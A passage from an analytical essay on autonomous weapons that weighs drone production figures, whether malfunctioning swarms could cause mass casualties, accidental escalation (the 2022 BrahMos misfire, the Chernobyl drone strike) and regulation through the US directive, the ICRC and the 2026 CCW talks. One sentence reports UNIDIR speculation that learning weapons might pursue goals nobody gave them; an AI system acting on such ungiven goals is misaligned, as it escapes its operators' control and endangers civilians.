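Estimates for Russia differ more. UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026) splits the 5,800 a month into about 3,000 jet-powered and 2,800 piston-engine drones, which would total roughly 70,000 a year. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives only 2,000 jet-powered drones a month. LB.ua cites a Politico figure of 36,000 Gerans a year. The order for more than 100,000, reported in Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026), may include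 other types, and the figure counts drones ordered rather than delivered.

The American order is far smaller, but it is one contract rather than a national total. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that the army aimed to buy at least a million drones within two to three years.

Chinese companies build most of the world's small consumer drones, which gives some idea of what China could make. LB.ua reports that most components of Russia's Geran-5 are Chinese.

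### When do bounded weapons add up to a catastrophe?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a swarm of tens of millions of small armed drones sent to kill, for example, all the men of a certain age in a city. According to The Conversation, he claimed that a programme funded like the Manhattan Project could develop such a swarm within 18 to 24 months, and that one person could release a million of these weapons against people who would have virtually no defence. Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called this vision "extreme", but he did not defend autonomous weapons and wanted an "umbilical cord" between each machine and a person.

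Kallenborn worries about much smaller numbers, such as 1,000 small drones over a city, each deciding whom to kill. He thinks large armed swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could kill so many people and people could not fully control them. In an earlier article, he wrote that swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not that of the largest nuclear weapons. The bombs killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki.

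Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, use a higher threshold for a global catastrophe, which is at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They doubt that autonomous weapons will soon cause one, because of cost, supply and delivery.

They discuss a cost estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. If a tiny armed drone costs $100 and half of all drones succeed, causing 100,000 casualties takes 200,000 drones, or $20 million. Delivery doubles this to $40 million. They compare this with about $4.9 million for one American B61 nuclear bomb and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead, and conclude that swarms may be slightly less cost-effective than most weapons of mass destruction.

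Cost matters a great deal to a government choosing how to kill a city's population, but it doesn't limit accidents in the same way, because an army that buys drones to win battles takes on the risk of a harmful fault without spending anything more.

The supply argument is weaker now than when Maas and colleagues made it. They relied partly on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. At the rate Ukrainian intelligence reported for August 2026, Russia makes that many in about 11 days. Their chapter did warn that a war between major powers could raise production quickly.

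Aguirre's assumption that half the drones succeed looks too high for war. Ukraine says that its drones killed or wounded about 302,000 Russian soldiers between January 1 and October 25, 2026. If it built drones at a rate of 10 million a year, it built about 27 for each soldier killed or wounded. But many of those drones were scouts, hit vehicles or never flew, and soldiers have jammers and shelter that civilians lack. An attack on an undefended city could therefore take far fewer drones per casualty.

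| Killed or wounded | Drones needed at Aguirre's rate | Drones needed at the Ukrainian rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 270,000 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 2.7 million |
| 1 million | 2 million | 27 million |

Ukraine's yearly output already exceeds what is needed for a million casualties at Aguirre's rate. But a fault can harm people only through weapons that are active, and few of those drones are in the air at once. Ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day. If each flies once for 20 minutes, with flights spread evenly over the day, only about 380 are in the air on average. If each instead lands and waits in ambush for 18 hours, about 20,500 are active at once.

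Delivery is therefore the stronger reason for doubt. A million short-range drones would have to be within a few kilometres of people before a failure could kill anyone. Long-range drones avoid this problem but are much scarcer. If all 1,560 in Russia's May raid had been autonomous, had reached cities by mistake and had killed 20 people each, 31,200 people would have died. That would be one of the worst disasters of the century, but only about 3 percent of a million deaths.

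Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, whose work Maas and colleagues discuss, argue that a command error in a very large autonomous army could do as much damage as a deliberate attack. Even then, they expect widespread instability more than global destruction. Turchin thinks drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if drones became extremely cheap, defences fell behind and armies adopted swarms as strategic weapons, all before more advanced AI arrived.

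Based on the figures for 2026, a fault in the weapons active at one time could kill thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, but not a million. The toll is limited because few weapons are active at once. That limit would weaken if armies filled a front with waiting drones or kept a large swarm permanently on alert, even if no weapon became more powerful.

### Five questions about any group of weapons

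A reader who hears about a new weapon or swarm can estimate how far its limits hold by asking five questions:

1. How many weapons are active at once, and how many munitions does each carry? Weapons in a warehouse do not count.
2. How many of them run the same software? This is the largest number that one programming fault is likely to affect.
3. Do they take targets from one another or from one system? If so, a false report can misdirect all of them, even if their software differs.
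4. Can machines reload or recharge them without a person? If so, the munitions in the depot count too.
5. Can somebody stop them by a means that does not depend on the part that has failed? A recall sent over the swarm's own network does not qualify if the network is the problem. A power switch that the crew can reach does, and so does an air defence that can shoot the weapons down.

The table applies the questions to three cases. The answers about software in the Russian raid are inferences, because Russia does not publish such details.

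| Question | One Phalanx gun | Russia's May 2026 raid | 1,000 linked autonomous drones (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active at once | 1 gun with 1,550 rounds | At most 1,560 drones | 1,000 drones with one munition each |
| Shared software | Only one gun | Probably, within each model | Yes |
| Shared targeting | No, if it uses only its own radar | Probably little; operators set most routes before launch | Yes |
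| Automatic resupply | No, sailors reload it | No | No |
| Independent means of stopping | The crew can cut its power | Ukrainian air defences | Only if the drones are within reach of air defences |

Shared software, links between weapons and automatic reloading can affect the potential harm more than the size of the force does. Suppose one army launches 1,000 unlinked single-shot drones, half running one program and half running an unrelated one. Another launches 200 linked drones that each drop one bomb and fly back to robots that reload them from a store of 5,000 bombs. A single software fault can cause at most 500 wrong attacks in the first army, but 5,000 in the second unless somebody notices in time and can reach the robots.

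## Can the harm exceed what the munitions themselves destroy?

The munitions on a failing weapon limit how many wrong attacks it can make, but they limit the total harm only if that harm is confined to the people and objects hit. A single wrong attack can start a war or break something that many other people depend on. A weapon that has stopped obeying its operators can also keep its own side out of an area without firing.

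### An attack that starts the fighting

The fully autonomous drone Scharre describes can return, so commanders could send it on patrol before any fighting has begun. He argues that they may then be letting it decide whether to start hostilities, as well as which targets to attack.

He thinks countries may well avoid such patrols in peacetime but finds them entirely plausible in a crisis. An uncrewed aircraft can enter dangerous airspace without risking a pilot, and an autonomous one can react quickly and defend itself if jamming cuts its link.

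The drone may correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it. Its commanders would be pleased in a war, but in a standoff they may not have wanted to attack anything yet. Better recognition software would not prevent this failure, because the drone identified its target correctly.

A small magazine gives little protection against escalation, because the first missile may be enough to start a war. Once the other side fires back, the harm depends on the munitions of both armies. Suppose a wrong attack kills five people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that kills 50,000. The risk of war then adds an average of 50 deaths to the five. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance would add five, doubling the average toll. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of war, but a count of the drone's missiles leaves out that risk.

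### One warhead at Chernobyl

On the night of February 14, 2025, a drone with an explosive warhead hit the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch over the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986. Ukraine blamed Russia, and the Kremlin denied responsibility, according to The Independent's *Chernobyl unable to stop radiation leak after Russian drone strike* (2025). There is no public evidence that the drone chose its own target, and someone may have aimed it there deliberately. The strike is still relevant here because engineers have measured the damage one warhead did.

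Delo.ua's *ЕБРР оценивает ремонт Чернобыльского укрытия после удара дрона в 500 млн евро* reports figures from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which helped pay for the arch. The drone pierced about 15 square metres of cladding and damaged about 200 square metres of steel panels. The arch was no longer airtight, and its ventilation, climate control and some of its cranes stopped working. The fire lasted 17 days. Firefighters drilled more than 300 holes in the arch to put it out, so the response caused some of the damage, as it did near Palmdale in 1956.

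The bank expects repairs to cost at least €500 million. That is €2.5 million for each square metre of damaged panel, so most of the money must be for other work. The repairs have to restore the ventilation and pressure control, and make it safe to continue dismantling the unstable 1986 shelter underneath, which contains about 190 tonnes of nuclear fuel debris.

In December 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the arch had lost its "primary safety functions", including the ability to confine radioactive material, though its load-bearing structures had no permanent damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Raises Concerns About Safety at Chernobyl*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *UN agency says sarcophagus covering ruined Chernobyl reactor lost key functions* (2025) reported that radiation levels stayed normal.

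The worst harm from the damage to Chornobyl's shield may still be avoided. The bank's president, Odile Renaud-Basso, told Politico in November 2026 that there was no immediate danger, but that the repair had to be finished by 2030. After that, corrosion could become irreversible in a structure built to last 100 years. By October 2026, the G7 governments had promised €260 million, about half the cost of the repair, according to *G7 pledges 260 million euros to repair Chornobyl's shield* (Mukhina, 2026).

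Corrosion is slow, so people have several years to prevent further harm. They would have minutes if a warhead burst a chlorine tank, or perhaps hours if it breached a dam. Dubber and Lazar compared a rogue weapon to an industrial accident, and a weapon that hit a chemical works could cause such an accident.

Defenders of the limited-harm argument can reply that such strikes need a vulnerable site within reach. Even a hit may do little, as when a stray drone struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia without cutting off any electricity. Commanders also generally know where the reactors, dams and chemical works are and can plan routes that avoid them. This is a good reply, but it relies on navigation and planning and has little to do with the size of the magazine.

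### A weapon that its own side must avoid

Scharre and Borrie warn of accidental mining, in which an army has to stay away from its own weapon because nobody can be sure what it will do. Scharre thinks such a weapon could close a much wider area than a minefield does. The weapon also moves, so nobody can mark the danger on a map.

Suppose an army loses track of a Harpy with 40 friendly radars within its range. The Harpy can destroy only one of them. But to be safe, the army has to switch off all 40 for more than two and a half hours, until the Harpy must have run out of fuel. The army loses more than 100 radar-hours of cover, and enemy aircraft might get through while the radars are off.

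The endurance limit works well in this example because everybody knows when the danger has passed. It works less well for a drone that has landed to wait in ambush, or for a gun on mains power. The ammunition limit doesn't help until the magazine is empty and people know it. A gun that has, or might have, one round left can keep a repair crew away as well as a full one can.

UNIDIR raises the possibility that weapons that learn from data could come to pursue goals nobody gave them, such as keeping everybody, friend or enemy, out of an area. This is speculation, but a weapon could also keep everybody out simply because its radio had failed.

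An army can avoid its own failing weapon without anyone dying, and it may be able to wait or shoot the weapon down. The army mostly loses time, and how much that matters depends on what it needed to do in the area.

### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

A much-studied accident between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, supports the view that most weapon accidents do not escalate. On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. It was almost certainly a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The BrahMos flies to coordinates that its crew has entered, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The missile apparently had no self-destruct device, and nobody could stop it after launch.

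The times below are in Pakistani time and come mainly from the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), which reconstructed the flight from official statements and press reports. The date of the dismissals comes from Janes (2022).

| Date and time in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 9, 18:43 | Pakistani radar detects the missile near Sirsa, 104 km inside India |
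| 18:46 | The missile crosses the border |
| 18:50 | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu |
| Next six hours or so | Pakistan stops military and civilian flights and puts bases and strike aircraft on alert |
| March 10 | Pakistan's military describes the flight to the press |
| March 11 | India acknowledges an accidental firing |
| March 14, 13:00 | The Pakistani bases come off alert |
| August 23 | India dismisses three air force officers |

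The missile had no working warhead and, by Pakistan's count, flew for less than seven minutes, but the country's airspace closed for nearly six hours and the alert lasted almost five days.

Pakistan's account of the flight may be partly wrong. Its officers gave the speed as Mach 2.5 to 3 and said the missile covered 124 kilometres of Pakistani airspace in 3 minutes and 46 seconds. That is about 550 metres a second, or less than Mach 2 at high altitude, so the figures are inconsistent unless the missile slowed sharply. Indian officials said the missile was launched near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected it, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks Ambala is the more likely launch site. An air force that makes a mistake about a missile's launch site may also misjudge where it is going.

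India said nothing to Pakistan at first. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), India's air force shut down its missile systems to prevent another launch, but nobody used the hotline between the two armies' commanders. In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, the political scientist Christopher Clary notes that a 1991 agreement obliges each side to report accidental airspace violations without delay. He also suggests that India may not have known at first where the missile had gone. India's defence minister told parliament that the landing in Pakistan was "later learnt".

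Pakistan's public response was restrained. Its military spokesman called the missile "certainly unarmed" and did not accuse India of firing it intentionally, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*. Gluck (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan*, found no public threat of retaliation. In private, Pakistan may have come much closer to retaliating. Bloomberg's sources said that it had prepared to fire a similar missile at India, but held back because a first assessment suggested that something was wrong. Neither government confirmed this.

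Several things seem to have kept the accident from escalating. The missile damaged some homes but killed nobody. The analyst interviewed in South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* noted that it came alone and that Pakistan saw no unusual troop movements or radio traffic, which pointed to an accident. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, observed that relations were fairly calm at the time. Zia Mian and M. V. Ramana wrote in Scientific American that the BrahMos was apparently not designed to carry nuclear weapons. This was less clear to the people who had to decide how to respond, because a Pakistani official told Reuters that the missile was nuclear-capable.

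Safe design may have contributed a little, but the calm between the two countries was luck. Indian sources said "certain factors" had kept any target already programmed into the missile out of danger, and Bloomberg's sources said the warhead never armed because the missile did not reach its destination.

### Why one accident cannot settle the rate

The defenders can cite several incidents that did not start a war. A Soviet missile landed in China in 1986, a pilotless Soviet fighter killed a man in Belgium in 1989, and dozens of drones strayed into NATO countries in 2026. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner during a skirmish with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people on board. Iran did not accept that it was a mistake, but no wider war with the United States followed.

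If a share p of such accidents started a war, the chance that none of n accidents would start one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the highest p for which that chance is at least 5 percent, a common cut-off in statistics.

| Accidents, none of which started a war | Highest rate that the record does not rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |

The BrahMos accident alone is therefore very weak evidence about how often such accidents escalate. Twenty accidents without escalation would show that escalation is not the usual result, but the rate could still be about one in seven, a terrible risk between nuclear powers.

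The accidents also have to be comparable, and most of them happened in calm times. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war in calm times and a 1 in 5 chance in a crisis, and that only one accident in 100 happens in a crisis. About two-thirds of the wars would then come from that 1 percent of accidents. An army could see hundreds of harmless accidents and learn very little about the crisis rate, which is the rate that matters for Scharre's drone because he expects commanders to send it out in a crisis.

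India and Pakistan had such a crisis in 2019. Pakistan captured an Indian pilot after both countries carried out air strikes, and India reportedly threatened a missile attack if Pakistan did not return him unharmed. If the BrahMos had landed that week, Pakistan could easily have taken it for the threatened attack. Both Clary and the Federation of American Scientists make this comparison, and it is a more serious objection to the defenders' record than the small number of cases.

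India's government later told the Delhi High Court that the accident could have led to a warlike situation (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*). The government was defending its dismissal of an officer, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

### What autonomy adds

These dangers exist without autonomous weapons too. People entered the coordinates of the BrahMos missile, and armies have long lost the use of ground they mined themselves. Autonomy could still make each danger worse, mainly because it leaves less time to respond and fewer people who know what happened.

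Clary told Bloomberg that Pakistan had only a few minutes, or even seconds, to respond while the BrahMos was in the air. Pakistan could wait because its officers did not have to respond at once. If both sides had autonomous weapons on patrol that returned fire within five seconds, they could exchange six rounds of attacks in the 30 seconds that a supervisor might need to understand the first. UNIDIR lists this still hypothetical "flash war" among the possible causes of failure, by analogy with the sudden crashes that trading programs have caused in financial markets.

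Autonomy also makes it harder to judge intent. A government whose drone has attacked can blame the software, and a rival can't easily tell whether that is true. The evidence that reassured Pakistan, a lone missile and no troop movements, would be just as useful after an attack by an autonomous drone, but in a crisis troops are probably already moving. Some doubt persisted even in the BrahMos case, where people were plainly involved. Pakistan rejected what it called India's "purported closure" of the matter and asked for a joint investigation, according to Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*, and Kazmi, in a paper for a Pakistani institute, questions whether the launch was an accident.

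Finding the cause was slow even with people to question. India first blamed a technical malfunction, then human error. Kazmi recounts that its air force eventually found that a convoy commander had not made sure the missiles' combat connectors were unplugged before the launcher moved. One dismissed officer blamed two colleagues for ignoring warnings on the screen. The dismissals came five and a half months after the launch.

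But the crew knew at once that a missile had launched, and the air force could shut down the others. If a drone attacks after losing contact, its operators may first hear of it from the enemy. They could truthfully say that nobody ordered the attack, but they could not explain why it happened, since, as UNIDIR notes, even the people who run a neural network do not fully understand how it reaches its results. They also could not promise that the other drones with the same software would not attack next, which is probably what the other side would most want to know.

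An uncrewed weapon may calm a crisis in one respect, because it carries no pilot who could be captured. In 2019, the captured pilot was the reason for India's reported threat.

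## What do rules on autonomous weapons require by way of limits?

Hardly any rule requires an army to give an autonomous weapon a small magazine, a short battery life or a tight geofence. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war restricts how armies use them, the US Department of Defense has its own policy, and in September 2026 the members of a UN weapons convention agreed on a non-binding text.

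### The American directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing to provide sufficient confidence that an autonomous weapon will complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" that fits what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing.

Scharre (2023) compared this wording with the 2012 version and found that the limit on area was new, since the old text limited only time. He also noted that the old text required the tests to "ensure" the result, which is stricter. The newer wording is probably more realistic, because nobody can guarantee the behaviour of software with thousands of undiscovered errors. But the directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient, whereas American missile ranges set one for their termination systems.

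The rule covers attacks, not movement, so a drone that strays 100 kilometres complies as long as it attacks nothing there. The rule also works only if the weapon can detect that it has left its limits, which a spoofed drone may be unable to do. If jamming has cut the radio link, the drone cannot get an answer from its operator either.

The rule does little to limit harm inside the permitted area. A drone with six missiles and wrong target data could fire all six at the wrong vehicles in ten minutes without exceeding its time or area limits.

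Three senior officials have to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces field it. They check that the design meets the time-and-area rule and minimises the consequences of failures. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Human Rights Watch, which called the 2023 directive inadequate, knew of no weapon that had gone through the review in the ten years since the directive's first version.

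The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The time-and-area rule still applies after a waiver, but the three officials no longer have to check that the weapon follows it. Urgent need is most likely in a war, when the forces will have the most weapons in the air.

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not cover the software agents that Dubber and Lazar thought more dangerous than weapons.

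These clauses are from the January 2023 version, which GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, still listed as the newest in June 2026. The presidential memorandum's 90-day deadline for an update passed on September 3, and it is not clear that the Pentagon met it.

### What the law of war already demands

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, starts from rules that already bind every army. The law of war bans weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. It also makes people responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful.

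That judgement is difficult with an autonomous weapon, because the commander doesn't know which target it will choose, or exactly when and where it will strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that the commander has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. This is possible only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small.

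A rough calculation shows why area and time matter. If one vehicle an hour that matches the weapon's target profile passes through every ten square kilometres, a drone that searches ten square kilometres for half an hour will meet such a vehicle on about every second flight. A drone that searches 400 square kilometres for two hours will meet about 80. A commander might be able to assess the first case, and perhaps have somebody check the road beforehand, but nobody can judge 80 unknown vehicles in advance. Halving both the area and the time cuts the number to a quarter.

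The same limits reduce the harm a failing weapon can do, because they reduce the number of wrong targets it can find. The law requires a result but does not specify how to achieve it, so a commander could comply by setting a geofence, choosing a weapon with a short battery life or using the weapon in an empty stretch of sea.

Since May 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty limiting autonomous weapons. It would ban those that target people and those whose behaviour people cannot sufficiently predict or explain. For all others, it would limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of use, and confine them to places without civilians. It would also require effective human supervision and timely deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction.

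Much of this is already normal practice. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Many are fixed in place, and people supervise nearly all of them. Opponents of a treaty could fairly cite this as evidence that armies set sensible limits without one. The ICRC answers that armies have begun to loosen the limits on where they use these weapons and what they target, and that swarms add to the danger.

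A 2020 study by the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, grouped the possible controls under three headings: the weapon's own settings, such as its targets, area and operating time; the surroundings in which people use it; and how they supervise it. Controls on the surroundings can still work when the weapon's software fails, because they do not depend on it. If soldiers have cleared everybody out of a valley and closed the roads, a gun with wrong target data has nobody to shoot unless it can leave the valley.

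### The experts' text of September 2026

The forum for treaty talks has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on the "elements" of a possible instrument. The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of September 4.

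The limits took shape in the chair's working draft. The version of December 18, 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains these measures:

- States should restrict the scale of an operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
- They should keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and use it only against military objects.
- They should make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without a person's intervention, for example through learning while it operates.
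- They should make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it has "self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms".

All four are recommendations. A separate clause bans the use of such weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects, but only to the extent that the law of war already requires.

The adopted report differs from this draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what delegations removed, partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States. The removals included references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The list does not include the limits on time, area and number of attacks, so these probably survived in some form.

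Removing design and development from the text matters a great deal for limiting the harm a failing weapon can do. Commanders can choose a short mission or a small area on the day, but engineers have to build in a self-destruct device years earlier. A text that covers only use may still indirectly put pressure on designers, since nobody wants to buy a weapon that commanders aren't allowed to use.

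The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had already dropped a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing. In the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making or buying weapons that nobody can use lawfully. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explained on September 3 that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

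The definition is fairly broad. In den Bosch said that it depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose, according to the United Nations transcript for September 4. It would therefore seem to cover a piloted drone whose software can choose a new target after jamming cuts the link. A weapon that looks for any tank of a certain type is covered, but one that attacks only a specific formation chosen by the attack's planners is not.

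At the same session Türkiye accepted the text only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. It also did not read the rule on mission parameters as barring a weapon from acting on its own within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, a drone with bad target data breaks no rule by firing all six of its missiles within those limits.

### The conference of November 2026

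The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven members (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating binding rules. Campaigners also wanted a deadline, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, a treaty attached to the convention.

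The UN talks ran into the early hours of November 21. According to the Turkish news site Anews, the experts will work for two more years, in 2027 and 2028, on an instrument whose legal force is undecided, and then recommend what form it should take. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

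Supporters of a treaty were in the majority. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 supporting countries, and the Guardian, as cited by LB.ua, counted more than 100. Ukraine was among those that supported or would accept a protocol, although it is fighting a war with drones. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

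The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Russia had explained its opposition at a preparatory meeting in September, arguing that the law of war already applies in full to these weapons, that they could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The United States also prefers national guidelines, and it had sought flexibility over how people exercise their judgement, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported after the September session.

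At the same preparatory meeting, Austria replied that differing national interpretations would undermine the law, and that more discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. The ICRC worries that armies' habits may soon be hard to reverse. It points out that states banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. In a working paper for the September session, it called the draft elements a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations (ICRC, 2026).

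The American directive gives the national approach some support, because it is clearer than the experts' draft about what a weapon must do when it can't keep to its limits. But a national rule protects other countries only as far as the country that writes it chooses. Latvians and Estonians have no say in the safeguards on the drones that stray over their borders, whichever army launched them.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. The General Assembly offers another route to a treaty, because no single state can block a vote there. A treaty could pass there without Russia or the United States, but it would bind them only if they joined.

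### Would these rules contain a failure?

The table compares the directive, the treaty that the ICRC wants and the experts' December draft.

| Test | American directive | ICRC's proposed treaty | Experts' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the time and area of attacks | Yes | Yes | Recommended |
| Limits the number of attacks | Not by name | Probably, as part of "scale" | Recommended |
| Caps the weapons active at once | No | Not expressly | Not expressly |
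| Requires a stop independent of the failing software | No | Not expressly | No |
| Binds | US forces; officials can waive the senior review | States that join, if states ever agree on it | Nobody |

The effect of a limit on the number of attacks depends on whether it applies to each drone or to the whole operation. Suppose an army launches 1,000 one-way drones, each permitted one attack within 20 minutes and inside a small area. If the limit applies to each drone, every drone complies, and a shared fault can still cause 1,000 wrong attacks. If it applies to the whole operation, the commander has to set a total before the launch. The draft refers to the engagements that "LAWS" can undertake, and the plural fits either reading. Even on the stricter reading, the commander chooses the total and could split the launch into ten operations of 100 drones.

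The directive regulates types of weapon but not how many of each the forces use. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. An increase in numbers does not trigger a review, so the forces could go from 100 drones to 10,000 without one. The directive does require tests to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which should help with swarms if the testers fly enough drones together.

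None of the three clearly requires a limit on fleet size. Such a limit would be easy to write but hard to verify, since an inspector can count drones in a warehouse but not those an army has in the air on a given night. Governments at war would also be slow to accept one.

The "and/or" in the draft weakens the provision on stopping a weapon. An army could comply with only a recall signal, which an enemy can jam, or only a self-destruct command that runs on the same computer as the faulty targeting program. The American directive also does not require a separate device for stopping a weapon. It refers designers to a general military safety standard, and one of the directive's principles is that people must be able to "disengage or deactivate" a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

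The convention's members wrote a stronger rule in their 1996 protocol on mines, which requires scattered anti-personnel mines to have both a self-destruct device and a back-up, and limits how many may fail. A similar clause for loitering munitions could require a termination unit with its own sensors and power supply, and set a maximum failure rate. Removing the references to reliability from the experts' text was a step away from such a rule.

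The weight, cost and vulnerability of such a unit are reasonable objections to putting one on a small drone, which might carry a simple timer instead. These objections are much weaker for a large aircraft with a dozen missiles.

Under the convention's general rules, countries that join a protocol stay bound by it towards one another in a war, even if another country in the war has not joined. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore avoid the main weakness of the 1907 convention on sea mines. A country that gives notice to leave stays bound for a year, or until the fighting ends if it is at war when the year is up. But each country decides whether to join, and the experts are not due to recommend a protocol until 2028 at the earliest.
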